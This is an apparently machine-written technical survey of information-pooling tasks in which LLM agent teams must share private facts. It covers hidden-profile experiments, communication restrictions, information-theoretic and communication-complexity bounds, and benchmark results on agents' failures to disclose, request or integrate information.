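# Information-pooling tasks where restricted communication among AI agents fails

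## What pooling facts means, and how communication is restricted

An information-pooling task can be solved from a group's combined facts but not from any one member's facts. Medical teams, hiring committees and teams of AI agents all face such tasks. An agent here is a program that runs on a large language model (LLM) and has its own instructions and material to read. Developers now use teams of agents for software, document review and joint decisions. Agents cannot see each other's material, so a private fact, meaning a relevant fact that only one agent has, can affect the team's answer only if that agent puts it into a message (disclosure) and the recipient uses it correctly (integration).

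Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give a minimal example in which one agent knows which connector a customer ordered and another knows which connector arrived. Neither can tell alone whether the right connector arrived, but a message naming the connector resolves it. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *TeamGym*, built harder cases from contracts, company filings, biomedical papers and source code. For each decision, they searched for a set of facts that supports the right answer only when none is missing, then divided those facts among different agents.

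### When every agent sees the same question

Much of the research on AI teams is about ordinary debate rather than pooling facts. In an ordinary debate, several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Their messages contain arguments and opinions, but no facts that the recipient lacks.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) formalizes the difference in a short proof. Let Y be the right answer, S the material that every agent receives, and X₁, …, X_K the extra material that each of K agents alone receives. The conditional mutual information I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | S) measures how much the extra material as a whole reveals about the answer to someone who already has S. It is zero when all agents get the same prompt. Agents compose their messages from S, their own extra material, earlier messages and chance, and processing cannot create information about Y that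 the inputs lack. So if the extra material reveals nothing about Y beyond S, the discussion transcript, however long, adds nothing to S for an ideal reader.

Unlike an ideal reader, an LLM may answer better after more computation on the same prompt, and arguing with other agents is one way to add computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi averaged results that Choi and colleagues published in 2025 for 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a majority vote over the five agents' opening answers 74.7%. The messages in those tests gave agents each other's opinions but no new facts, and replacing the debate with a vote would have raised average accuracy.

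When facts are private, an agent can depend heavily on what the others tell it. For example, suppose three agents each see the result of one coin toss and are asked whether the total number of heads is odd. An agent that knows all three results can answer with certainty, but an agent that knows only one or two can only guess, so hearing from just one colleague doesn't help.

### The evacuation task

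To study real decisions, which are rarely as clear-cut as coin tosses, researchers most often use a hidden profile. In this design, the facts that everyone shares favour a wrong option, while the private facts together favour the right one. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) uses a hidden profile in which four agents must choose West City, East Town or North Hill as their evacuation destination.

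All four agents receive the same seven facts. Three describe the routes: a bridge over the river leads to West City, a tunnel leads to East Town, and a driveway and walking trails lead to North Hill. Three describe the shelter. West City's hotels are ready with supplies, East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and North Hill has a usable school that lacks privacy. The seventh fact is that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. North Hill is the right answer, but these facts make it look like the worst of the three.

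Each agent also receives one fact of its own.

| Agent | Private fact | What the agent can make of it alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The river level is just below the bridge | The bridge is still usable |
| 2 | A dam upstream will release water in a minute | The river will rise, from a level the agent does not know |
| 3 | The supply truck was heading to the tunnel | The tunnel seems to be in use |
| 4 | A massive fire blocks the supply truck | There is a fire, at a place the agent does not know |

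The bridge stays open when the river is just below it, and it might also stay open if water is released into a low river. Only someone who knows both that the river has almost reached the bridge and that more water is coming can conclude that the bridge is about to flood. The tunnel also requires combining two facts. The truck was on its way there and the fire has blocked it, so the fire is on the tunnel route. This rules out West City and East Town and leaves North Hill, where the mudslide has covered only the walking trails and the driveway is open.

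Suppose agent 2 never mentions the dam and the other three agents disclose everything. The group correctly rules out East Town. It then compares West City, which has a bridge above the water and well-stocked hotels, with North Hill, which has blocked trails and a school that lacks privacy. West City looks clearly better, and nothing in the discussion indicates that a fact is missing. If agent 4 is silent instead, the group rules out the bridge and goes to East Town, through the fire. Agent 1's silence probably does less harm, since a cautious group might avoid a bridge downstream of an opening dam even without knowing the exact water level.

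The whole solution takes four short sentences, so the task needs very little communication capacity. It is hard because agent 2 has no particular reason to send its sentence. Li and colleagues do not tell the agents that their facts differ, and an agent that does not know how high the river is may see the dam as a minor detail.

### Where the design comes from

The hidden profile comes from social psychology. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to pick the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight positive attributes, candidates B and C had four each, and all three had four negative attributes. In some groups, every member read the full profiles. In the others, each member read all four of A's negative attributes but only two of the eight positive ones, a different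 two for each member. Together, the four members still had all the information in the full profiles.

Of the 18 groups with full profiles, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with split profiles. Where Stasser and Titus had split the facts to favour B, the share of members who preferred B rose from 61% before discussion to 75% afterwards. They proposed that people mention only a sample of what they know. A fact that four people hold has four chances of coming up, while a private fact has one, and people tend to bring up facts that support the option they already prefer.

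These students talked face to face without restriction, and the experimenters had warned them that their colleagues might have different information. A group can therefore fail to pool its facts even when communication is open, so when a team of agents fails under restricted communication, the restriction may not be the cause.

Later studies have found the same result. In a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies, Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were split among members than when every member had all of them (as reported in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a later study of group decisions). Li and colleagues found a smaller effect in 2025, when they gave three such tasks to 24 groups of four people. With split facts, 12.5% of people chose correctly before a 15-minute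 group chat and 38.5% after it. With all the facts from the start, 60.4% chose correctly before any discussion. Researchers still use the design with people as well as machines. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) gave 138 three-person groups a hidden-profile hiring task to test whether an LLM can help them reach better decisions.

### Kinds of restriction

A restriction is any limit on what agents can tell each other. Some limits are deliberate and others are side effects of how a developer wired the system together. The main kinds are these:

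- No channel: agents answer separately and a vote decides, as in the majority vote described above.
- Fewer links: in one arrangement that Park and colleagues tested, a coordinator (an agent that decides who speaks) questions one participant per round while the rest stay silent.
- A token budget: in some of their tests Chu and Shen deliver at most 64 tokens, the word fragments in which LLMs read and write, and withhold any message that does not fit.
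- A fixed message format: Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, let each agent post a recommendation and at most one private clue per round.
- A filter or summary in between: in one experiment Park and colleagues deleted the messages of participants that held no needed fact before the final decision maker read the transcript.

A system's topology is the pattern of which agents can send messages to which others, so removing links changes the topology but imposing a token budget does not. Restrictions can be combined, and they also appear in experiments that are not about restriction. For example, Li and colleagues' standard prompt asks agents to keep each contribution to one or two sentences. That is enough space to report the news about the dam, but the limit may discourage an agent from listing all eight of its facts.

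Designers restrict messages partly because each one costs money to write and to read. According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, this cost grows roughly with the square of the number of debating agents. Messages can also spread errors. Park and colleagues found that later speakers built on an earlier speaker's unsupported claim. Designers may also have to keep one party's data away from another party's agent, or may want people to keep directing a large group of agents, which is harder when the agents can settle matters among themselves.

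### The full-information baseline and the communication gap

To measure what a team loses by having its facts split up, researchers need to know how well the same model does when nothing is split. The full-information baseline is the success rate of one agent that has all the facts. The communication gap is the drop from that baseline when several agents hold the same facts and must communicate:

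communication gap = success of one agent with all the facts − success of the team with the facts split

Park and colleagues measured an average gap of 22.9 percentage points across eight models and twelve collections of source material. On HiddenBench, Li and colleagues' benchmark, the averages were 80.7% with complete information and 30.1% with split facts. Each comparison uses the same task and facts, so a large gap cannot simply mean that the problems were too hard for the model.

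The baseline is a reference point that teams can exceed. In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) built a controller that picks the next speaker and the kind of contribution to request. Teams under its control sometimes did better than agents that had all the evidence from the outset. This can happen because an agent with every fact can still reason badly, and a well-run discussion uses more computation on the problem and may make the decisive facts harder to miss.

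A more serious limitation is that different faults can produce the same gap. Suppose the four agents in the evacuation task choose West City. The message about the dam may have been too long for the budget and never arrived. Agent 2 may have had room for it but sent something else. Or the message may have arrived, but no agent connected it with the level of the river. The score is the same in all three cases, but a larger message budget would help only in the first.

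Chu and Shen designed their experiments to tell such cases apart, and found all of them. The message format can cause the failure, as when the agents in the connector example exchange only their estimates of the probability that the connectors match. If there are two equally likely types, each agent correctly reports 50% whatever it has seen, so the reports don't help determine whether the connectors match. Chu and Shen define the loss from such a format as the lowest prediction error achievable from the reports minus the lowest achievable from the underlying facts. For the connectors, the loss is one bit, which is all the information needed to answer the question. On 60 test cases that mixed connector types with other specifications, combining the probabilities mathematically gave 44 right answers, and forwarding the specifications to an LLM gave 60.

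The sender can leave out the needed fact even when the message format has room for it. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent has an error code and a second has the manual for looking it up, so the first agent only needs to send the code. Gemma-4-E4B-it, a small Google model, left the code out in 32 of 50 exchanges. The recipient can also make a mistake after receiving all the information it needs. Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized Alibaba model, received a complete table of 1,024 entries in compressed form but looked up the right one in only 22 of 25 cases. It got all 25 right when they allowed it more reasoning before answering.

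A final score alone is not enough to find the fault. An experimenter can also read the messages to check which facts reached the agent that decides, or change one part of the system while holding the rest constant. Park and colleagues took the second approach with GPT-5.5 on 53 legal problems. When they raised the message limit from 32 to 128 tokens, success rose from 55.3% to 78.6%, which is good evidence that the lower limit was depriving the team of facts it needed. Raising the limit to 256 tokens did not improve success further, so the remaining failures must have had another cause.

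Researchers and designers interpret this kind of evidence in three ways. One view is that restriction loses information agents need, so a team with private facts does worse as its channels narrow. Another is that agents fail to disclose what they know or to use what they receive, so extra channel capacity would help them little. A third is that a few well-chosen messages are enough, and a designer who can identify them can cut the rest with little or no loss in performance.

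## The view that restricting messages loses information agents need

Whatever a team of agents tell each other, they cannot be right more often than a single decision-maker that reads all their material and always picks the answer most likely to be right. The decision-maker could match the team by writing all the team's messages itself and deciding from those alone. It does better than the team if the messages omit something that would change the best answer.

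Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, write this argument as an inequality. Let Y be the right answer, C all the material, and M the messages that the agents compose from it. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I is mutual information. As in the debates described earlier, composing messages creates no new information about Y, so the lowest error rate achievable from M is never below the lowest achievable from C. This holds however clever the agents are, provided they bring in no evidence from outside C, for instance by searching the web.

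Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, separate the errors that come from missing information from those that come from poor reasoning. In their model, each specialist reads a record and sends a short report to a coordinator, which must return a complete plan or correctly answer that none exists. If H is everything the coordinator has received, its lowest possible failure rate is

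V(H) = E[1 − maxₐ Pr(a is correct | H)]

The coordinator picks the plan a that is most likely to be correct given H, and V(H) is the average chance that this plan is wrong. A real coordinator fails at rate V(H) + e(H), where e(H) is the extra error from using H badly. More thinking can reduce e(H), but only new information from the records can reduce V(H). The model assumes that reports are accurate, that records do not change during planning, and that the probabilities of their possible contents are known.

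A coordinator can guarantee a correct answer exactly when one answer is right in every situation consistent with its information. Restricting messages therefore removes that guarantee when two situations that need different answers produce the same messages.

Ao and colleagues tested this on eight scheduling problems in which appointments could go to outside providers. An LLM planner got five schedules right using short reports that left some available providers unnamed. A second LLM reviewed the plans using the same reports, and the total stayed at five. A reviewer that could also open the records got all eight right, after reading an average of 2.25 more records. The sample was small, but poor reasoning did not cause the three failures, because the planner made the best possible decision from its reports in every case. Those decisions still had an average 45.4% chance of failure.

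### What a probability report leaves out

The inequality allows both sides to be equal, so it does not show that any particular restriction costs anything. Chu and Shen calculate the cost of one restriction, under which each agent may send only its own probability that the answer is yes. They use these symbols:

- Y is the answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no.
- S is the information that all agents share.
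- U = (U₁, …, Uₙ) is the private evidence, with Uᵢ held by agent i.
- Pᵢ* = Pr(Y = 1 | S, Uᵢ) is the probability that a perfect reasoner in agent i's position would report, and P* is the list of all these reports.

They score a forecast by its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. A confident correct forecast scores 0 and a forecast of 50% scores log 2. The lowest average loss achievable from some information Z together with S is the conditional entropy H(Y | S, Z), the uncertainty about Y that remains after reading both. In these terms, the loss from the format, which they call the reporting loss, is

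Δ_P = H(Y | S, P*) − H(Y | S, U)

The reports follow from S and U, so they tell nothing new to someone who already has both, and H(Y | S, U) equals H(Y | S, U, P*). Substituting this gives

Δ_P = H(Y | S, P*) − H(Y | S, U, P*) = I(Y; U | S, P*)

This is how much someone who had read every report could still learn about the answer from the private evidence. Bad estimates cannot cause it, because the definition assumes perfect estimates.

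In the connector example, both agents report 50% whatever they see. Someone who knows only the reports therefore has an uncertainty of log 2, while someone who knows the agents' types has none. The reporting loss is the difference, log 2, which is the one bit mentioned earlier, or about 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). This is the largest possible loss on a yes-or-no question.

Probability reports can also lose no information. Suppose a machine has a 50% chance of being faulty. Three agents all see the same inspection result, which is right 75% of the time, and each also has a private sensor that is right 70% of the time. The inspection and two of the sensors indicate a fault, but the third sensor does not.

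The inspection alone makes the odds of a fault 3 to 1. A sensor that indicates a fault multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and one that indicates no fault multiplies them by 3/7. Two agents therefore report odds of 7 to 1 (87.5%), and the third reports 9 to 7 (56.25%). The product of the three reports is 63 to 1, which counts the shared inspection three times. Dividing by 3 twice removes the extra copies and leaves 7 to 1. A reader with all the facts would get the same result, since 3 × 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7. In general, if Oᵢ is agent i's odds and O_S the odds from the shared information alone,

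joint odds = (O₁ × O₂ × … × Oₙ) / O_Sⁿ⁻¹

The rule works when the private facts are independent of each other once the answer is known. For example, if the machine is faulty, one sensor's mistake does not make another's more likely. The connector types are completely dependent, because anyone who knows that the connectors match can work out one type from the other. The evacuation task also depends on a combination of facts.

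Chu and Shen's experiments confirm both calculations. In the sensor task, the rule recovered the correct joint probability for all 32 patterns of readings from the probabilities reported by two Alibaba models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B. Averaging the reports instead raised the loss from 0.440 to 0.514 nats, so a designer can also lose information by combining good reports badly. In the test that mixed connector types with other specifications, both models' individual probabilities were exactly right, so the 16 errors from combining them were due to the format.

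They also tested whether Δ_P predicts the size of the loss. Each of two agents had a sensor reading and half of a code, and only the two halves together gave a further clue. Varying the reliability of the clue and the sensors produced nine settings, with reporting losses from 0 to 0.693 nats. For the larger Qwen model, the measured difference between combining probabilities and reading all the facts was within 0.020 nats of the prediction in every setting. For example, a predicted loss of 0.275 was measured at 0.290, and a predicted loss of 0.541 at 0.541.

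### Taking turns

The reporting loss applies to agents that each report once without hearing the others. Agents that take turns can sometimes recover more. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, analyse two agents, Alice and Bob, who must choose between actions 0 and 1. In one of their examples, the probability that action 1 is right is

0.5 + 0.20b₁ + 0.15b₁b₂ + 0.10b₁b₂b₃

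where each b is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Alice knows b₁ and b₃, and Bob knows b₂.

Suppose b₁ and b₃ are +1 and b₂ is −1. Alice cannot evaluate the terms that contain b₂, and they average to zero, so she reports 70%. Bob infers from this that b₁ is +1, adds what he knows and reports 55%. Alice infers b₂ from his report and arrives at 45%, the correct value, so they choose action 0.

Now suppose they may name only the action they prefer. Alice names action 1. Bob also names action 1, because 55% is still high enough to choose it, and Alice learns nothing from his answer. They settle on action 1, which is the worse choice. With these numbers, agents that exchange only actions choose differently from a fully informed decision-maker a quarter of the time, however many messages they exchange.

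Taking turns does not help with the connectors. The first report of 50% reveals nothing, so the reply and every later report are also 50%. Taking turns works for Alice and Bob because b₁ is informative by itself and each report then encodes everything that came before. This encoding also makes the method fragile, since a slightly overconfident report can lead the recipient to infer the wrong fact. When Shi and colleagues gave pretrained LLMs different views of the same maze, the models' stated probabilities were often no more useful than proposed moves. They became more useful once the researchers corrected the models' systematic errors in confidence.

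### Communication complexity and the lookup problem

An information-pooling task requires agents to exchange a minimum number of bits, however they encode their messages. Andrew Yao founded the study of this minimum, called communication complexity, in 1979. *Silo-Bench* (2026), a test of agent teams, uses communication complexity to grade tasks by difficulty.

The lookup task, in which one agent has an error code and the other has the manual, is a standard example. Suppose the manual lists K codes and whether each requires service. If only the agent with the manual may speak, its message has to cover every code, because it doesn't know which one the other agent has. With K = 64 there are 2⁶⁴ possible manuals. Any two of them differ on at least one code, so if the agent sent the same message for both, the recipient would get that code wrong for one of them. The agent therefore needs 2⁶⁴ different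 messages, which takes 64 bits. Allowing a small chance of error lowers the requirement, but it still grows in proportion to K.

If the agent with the code asks first, the question takes log₂ 64 = 6 bits and the answer takes one, so the total is 7 bits instead of 64. For a manual with 1,024 codes, the total is 11 bits instead of 1,024. A rule about who may speak, with no limit on message length, can therefore make a task require about nine times as many bits in the smaller case and 93 times as many in the larger one.

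Chu and Shen gave this task to both Qwen models, using 50 manuals with 16 codes and 50 with 64. At most 64 tokens could be delivered, and each entry was on a separate labelled line. When the agent with the code asked first, both models answered all 100 questions correctly. When a fixed program sent seven entries, as many as would fit, without knowing the question, they answered 74 correctly. The needed entry was among the seven in 29 cases. In the other cases the receiving agent had to guess, perhaps helped by knowing that exactly half the codes required service. In a control test the agent with the manual knew the code from the start, and both methods scored 100.

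A denser format removed the advantage of asking. One hexadecimal digit can represent four yes-or-no entries, so 16 digits can hold a 64-entry manual. The complete message, including the code to look up, took at most 33 tokens, while the labelled table alone had taken 460. The larger Qwen model then answered all 50 questions in a sample correctly with either method. The labelled format had wasted most of the allowed tokens, and a designer could have avoided this without raising the limit or letting the agents take turns.

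The limit mattered again for larger manuals. With 1,024 codes and a 64-token limit, the dense format gave 18 right answers out of 25, while asking first gave 25. The whole manual fit when the limit was raised to 256 tokens, but the model still answered only 22 correctly. Asking first avoided this problem by delivering one entry instead of the whole manual. Although its messages were the shortest, it took about eight times as much computation because more agents had to run.

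Chu and Shen use the terms sufficiency, selection and utilization for what the format, the sender and the recipient must each get right. The mathematics of reporting loss and communication complexity concerns sufficiency, although knowing the question first also makes selection easier. In the lookup task, for example, when the smaller Qwen model chose which entries to send before knowing the question, it sent 2.8 on average, and the needed entry arrived in only 10 of 100 cases. When the program chose under the same limit, the needed entry arrived in 29.

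In their connector test, a restriction also kept a team from sending facts it had room to send. When the agents spoke in turn under a 64-token limit, the smaller Qwen model answered 50 of 60 cases correctly and the larger one 53. In all 17 failures, the messages left out a needed fact, and the same models answered those cases correctly when they had all the facts. The first speaker was allowed 21 tokens and its three relevant facts took 19, but a cautious planning guide set a maximum of two facts.

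### How the need for messages grows

In *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026) prove how much communication three tasks need as they grow. They divide an input of length N equally among w agents, and each message carries one symbol. The agents are idealized transformers, the type of neural network that LLMs use. In the table, time means the length of the longest chain of steps that must happen in sequence, and the entries omit constant factors.

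| Task | Messages | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: find the value that belongs to a given key | Constant | Constant |
| State tracking: combine a sequence of operations in order | w | N/w + log w |
| k-hop reasoning: follow a chain of k facts | k | k |

In recall, every agent knows which key to look for and searches its own part of the list. The one agent that finds it reports the value. Adding agents lets the team search a longer list, but still only one message is useful, so a designer could block the others without losing information the team needs.

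State tracking includes deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, as in the coin tosses described earlier. Every bit affects the answer, so each agent must send at least one message. With 1,024 bits and 32 agents, each agent processes 32 bits, and pairs of agents then merge their results in five rounds. This takes roughly 37 sequential steps instead of 1,024. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also prove that a team can save time this way only if the number of messages grows with the number of agents. If a task needs only a constant number of messages however many agents share the input, one agent could already solve it in constant time.

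A question such as "Who is the boss of the friend of George?" requires k-hop reasoning with k = 2. One agent has to find George's friend before another can look up that person's boss. If the facts in a long chain alternate between two agents, each agent has to send its answer to the other before the next step, so the number of messages grows with the chain's length. Adding more agents does not shorten the chain. Allowing only three rounds of messages for a ten-step chain makes some versions of the task impossible, unless the agents can put more information in each message than the model allows.

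### Where the argument proves a cost and where it does not

These results prove that restricting messages hurts performance when the permitted messages cannot distinguish situations that need different answers. Two examples are the connector probabilities and a manual with 1,024 unpredictable entries paired with a one-way channel of 64 bits. A better model would not help in either case. But the proof applies to a particular task and limit, so it does not show that shorter messages are worse in general.

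Two reports can have the same length and give the same amount of information about each agent's own record, yet differ in value to the team. Ao and colleagues analyse two providers who must offer the same appointment slot. Suppose there are 100 slots, numbered 00 to 99, each provider has one free, and each may report one digit. If both report the first digit and the digits agree, ten slots remain possible, and the coordinator may need ten checks to find out whether the providers' free slots match. If one reports the first digit and the other reports the second, only one slot can suit both, and two checks are always enough. The designer gets this improvement by changing the instructions, without lengthening the messages.

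Some tasks need little communication. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) examines agents that exchange estimates until they agree, and proves that the benefit of such exchanges can fall exponentially as a task's communication complexity rises. It also shows that some conditions that earlier researchers used to prove good results already imply that a constant amount of communication is enough. One of these conditions is a form of the assumption that facts are substitutes, meaning that having one makes the others less valuable. The connector types are the opposite, since each is worthless without the other.

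Real agents also differ from the ideal decision-maker, so the bound predicts their performance less reliably. Tran and Kiela compared single agents with several kinds of team on multi-step questions. None of the agents had private facts. With up to 1,000 tokens of reasoning in total, single agents averaged 41.8%, debating teams 38.8%, and teams that passed partial results down a line 37.9%. This is the order expected from the inequality. But at 100 tokens, debate scored 37.0% and single agents 29.0%, and at 10,000 the single agents' advantage nearly disappeared.

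They then replaced 30% of the input tokens with random ones, and the single agent stayed ahead of the team that worked in sequence. At 70%, the team was clearly better. The inequality still held, because an ideal reader of the same damaged text could have matched the team. The real single agent did not, and breaking the work into steps may have helped the team ignore the noise. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi writes that applying the bound in practice requires the total amount of reasoning to be equal and the single agent not to get worse as its input grows longer.

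Long documents often violate the second condition. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues hid a sentence in documents of up to 100,000 words and asked Meta's Llama models to find it. A vote among eight agents that had each read the whole document was less than perfect at 14 of 121 combinations of document length and position. A team whose members each read only one part and passed on what they found did better, and was less than perfect at two.

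More messages also create more opportunities for error. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues calculate how mistakes accumulate when agents merge results in pairs to determine whether a string contains an odd number of ones. By their formula, if each merge has a 1% chance of being wrong, the final answer for a 64-bit string is wrong 36% of the time. All of those messages are necessary, so a real team could do badly even if it follows the optimal plan.

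A restricted format can help a weak model avoid mistakes. In Chu and Shen's test with the two-part code, the smaller Qwen model gave 19 invalid answers in 288 cases when it had to read all the facts. When these counted as errors, combining probabilities gave a lower loss than sending the facts in six of the nine settings, even though the probabilities contained less information in eight of the nine.

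The bound is also of little use in predicting failure when a task needs very little communication. Communication complexity gives the least that agents must exchange to succeed, and agents with ample room to exchange it can still fail. In the evacuation task, agent 2 could settle the others' doubts about the dam with a single bit if someone asked the right question, and the prompt allows it one or two sentences. TeamGym's 32-token limit deprived teams of facts they needed, but the same limit would not prevent the evacuation team from reaching a correct decision. LLM teams nevertheless did far worse on HiddenBench than agents that had complete information.

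## The view that agents fail to use the messages they already get

Even with an open channel, an agent may never ask for the fact it needs, may decide before the reply arrives, or may receive every fact and combine them wrongly. Researchers who attribute most of the communication gap to such failures conclude that the channel rarely limits current agents, so narrowing it might do little harm.

*Silo-Bench* describes LLM agents as "competent communicators but poor distributed reasoners". *CollabSim* (2026), a study of simulated teamwork, puts more weight on what agents don't say. Its researchers gave agents theories of collaboration to follow in a hidden-profile task, but the agents sometimes treated these as advice to be polite and agreed early instead of drawing out each other's facts.

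### Failing to ask, send or wait

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed almost every obstacle to communication. They divided 100 pieces of information among ten agents and gave each agent two tasks at a time, each needing four pieces. A public directory listed which agent held each piece, and agents could ask and send as often as they liked at no cost. The agents had instructions to maximize the group's total revenue. A simple program completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds by requesting every missing piece, granting every request and submitting each task as soon as it was finished. Teams of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 79% of that, teams of OpenAI's o3-mini 50%, and teams of its more capable o3 only 17%.

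The researchers then automated either the sending or the requesting. When the system granted every request, o3 teams reached 95% of the program's total, so these agents could ask and submit well enough. When the system made the requests, they reached only 15%, because they often did not send what others had asked for. Gemini 2.5 Flash teams were weaker at asking. They rose from 31% to 86% when the system made the requests, but did no better when it did the sending.

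This method does not separate the two skills perfectly. Teams of o3-mini fell from 50% to 17% when the system took over the asking, which should have made their work easier. The large number of automatic requests may have changed how they behaved. But a wider channel could not have helped these teams, since theirs already had no limit.

A team can also underuse an expert when every agent knows who the expert is. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports a test in which four agents rank equipment for survival on the moon. When all four had the expert information, their average error was 16.2, close to the 15.0 of a single expert. When only one had it and the others knew which one, the error was 25.4. Discussion itself therefore did little damage, but the team did not make full use of its expert. These scores cannot show whether the expert said too little or the others gave its facts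 too little weight.

Newer models can also decide too early. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) had a lead agent delegate parts of a programming task to workers. When the lead could keep working while its workers were busy, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three OpenAI models they used, often acted on partial results or finished before the workers did. These teams scored about 6 points lower than teams whose lead had to wait. Fuller instructions, including one to collect every report first, closed the gap.

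### The Silo-Bench experiments

*Silo-Bench* tests how agents use an open channel on a larger scale. For each of 30 computing tasks, a program generates random data, calculates the right answer and divides the data equally among 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 agents. The total data grows with the team, so each agent's share stays about the same size. Every agent's prompt explains the task and states that no agent can solve it alone. The agents decide for themselves who should do what.

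The tasks come in three levels, with ten tasks in each.

| Level | Communication needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | One agent can collect a partial result from each of the others | Find the largest number in the whole collection |
| II | Agents mainly need results from their neighbours in a line | Calculate running totals, for which each agent needs the sum of everything before its own part |
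| III | Any agent may need data from any other | Sort the whole collection |

Agents in *Silo-Bench* communicate through one of three protocols: direct messages to a named agent, broadcasts to everyone, or files in a shared store. They have up to 100 rounds, and whatever they send or write in one round becomes available in the next. Any agent can reach any other under all three protocols, so *Silo-Bench* measures how well agents use open communication and does not test the effect of restricting it.

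The success rate is the share of agents that submit the right answer. A second score, partial correctness, gives credit for answers that are close or partly right. Running every task once with each team size, protocol and model took 1,620 runs. The table gives the success rates.

| Model | Direct messages | Broadcast | Shared files | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38.9% | 40.4% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
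| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | 20.3% | 14.4% | 16.0% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B (Alibaba) | 10.5% | 4.5% | 9.5% | 8.2% |

The model mattered more than the protocol, and no protocol was best for all three models. The agents often organized themselves sensibly. In one search for the largest number, 20 DeepSeek agents sent nearly all their messages to a single agent, which is efficient.

Success rates fell even when the data was divided between only two agents. A single GPT-OSS agent given all of a two-agent team's data succeeded on 97%, 90% and 80% of attempts at Levels I, II and III. The team succeeded on 82%, 62% and 41%, which is 15% below the single agent's rate at Level I and 49% below it at Level III, in relative terms. These team figures average 62%, but the main results list 34% for two-agent GPT-OSS teams. If the lower number is right, the average relative loss was about 61%.

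DeepSeek's success rate at Level III fell from 36% with two agents to zero with 50. GPT-OSS teams of 50 also scored zero, but a single GPT-OSS agent scored only 27%, since it had 25 times as much data to read as in the two-agent problem. Larger problems therefore explain part of the drop. At Level I, the communication gap was 15 percentage points with both two and 50 agents, but with 50 it was three times as large a share of the baseline, because the baseline had shrunk.

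### Does partial credit show that agents failed to combine facts?

DeepSeek averaged 88% for partial correctness at Level I but only 62% for full success. *Silo-Bench* attributes this gap to agents failing to integrate information, assuming that agents with nearly right answers had obtained nearly all of it. Its partial-credit scoring does not support that assumption at any level.

At Level I, an agent gets credit for an answer within some tolerance of the right one. In one run, an agent received all the data but counted 619 items instead of 620, which is a real failure to combine facts. An agent that never heard about one item would also have submitted 619 and received the same score, although its error would have come from missing information.

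At Level II, agents get credit for each correct element in their own part, and they can often work out many elements alone. Suppose an agent has ten consecutive readings and must calculate the average of each reading and the two before it. It needs its neighbour's data only for the first two averages, so it can get the other eight right and score 80% without reading any messages.

The Level III score is the length of the longest correctly ordered series in the answer, as a share of the full length. *Silo-Bench* reports scores of 8% to 16% for teams of 50 or more, none of which succeeded fully. But an agent that obtained only 8 of 50 lists and merged them perfectly would also score 16%, even though its only failure was in collecting the data.

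The logs are better evidence. The researchers classified about 300 runs, of which 153 succeeded. Integration failures were common, with 86 runs in which the log confirmed that an agent had received all the data before it submitted a wrong answer. Agents stopped too early in even more runs. In 112, an agent submitted before it had heard from enough others, and one such agent had data from only 28 of 100 agents. (A run could have both faults.) The researchers also counted 90 runs in which agents submitted different answers, but this is a result of failure rather than a cause.

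Neither fault came from limits on how much the agents could communicate. Failed runs lasted an average of 12.7 of the 100 rounds allowed, and DeepSeek agents used an average of 7.5% of their context window. The test's rules did make early exits more harmful, because an agent that has submitted an answer takes no further part, so the others can no longer ask it for its data.

Better organization improved results without a wider communication channel. When DeepSeek teams with direct messages spent a round agreeing on a plan before exchanging data, success rose from 39.9% to 47.2% at Level II and from 11.5% to 17.8% at Level III, though most of the failures remained.

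### What agents put in their messages

If agents rarely ask or check, their messages should contain few questions or checks. Chun and Ahmed (2026), in *What Do Agents Communicate?*, examined 41,330 conversations in which three agents worked on mathematics, general questions or code. They read a sample of 400 and found five kinds of content: answers, reasoning, verification, references to another agent's message, and statements that an answer had not changed. They then used GPT-4o to label the full set. The agents ran on two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

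Most messages contained reasoning, an answer or both. How often messages included verification depended on the agents' roles. It appeared in 30% to 44% of messages in debates, where one agent's job is to criticize another, but in fewer than 10% when agents only read each other's answers and revised their own. On general questions, about 1% or fewer of the messages in the groups that only read and revised explicitly mentioned what another agent had written. None of the five message categories covered requests for information.

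These agents all saw the same question, so they had no private facts to ask for. The counts show that they tended to restate their own solutions unless a role required something else. This would do more harm in an information-pooling task, but the study did not include one.

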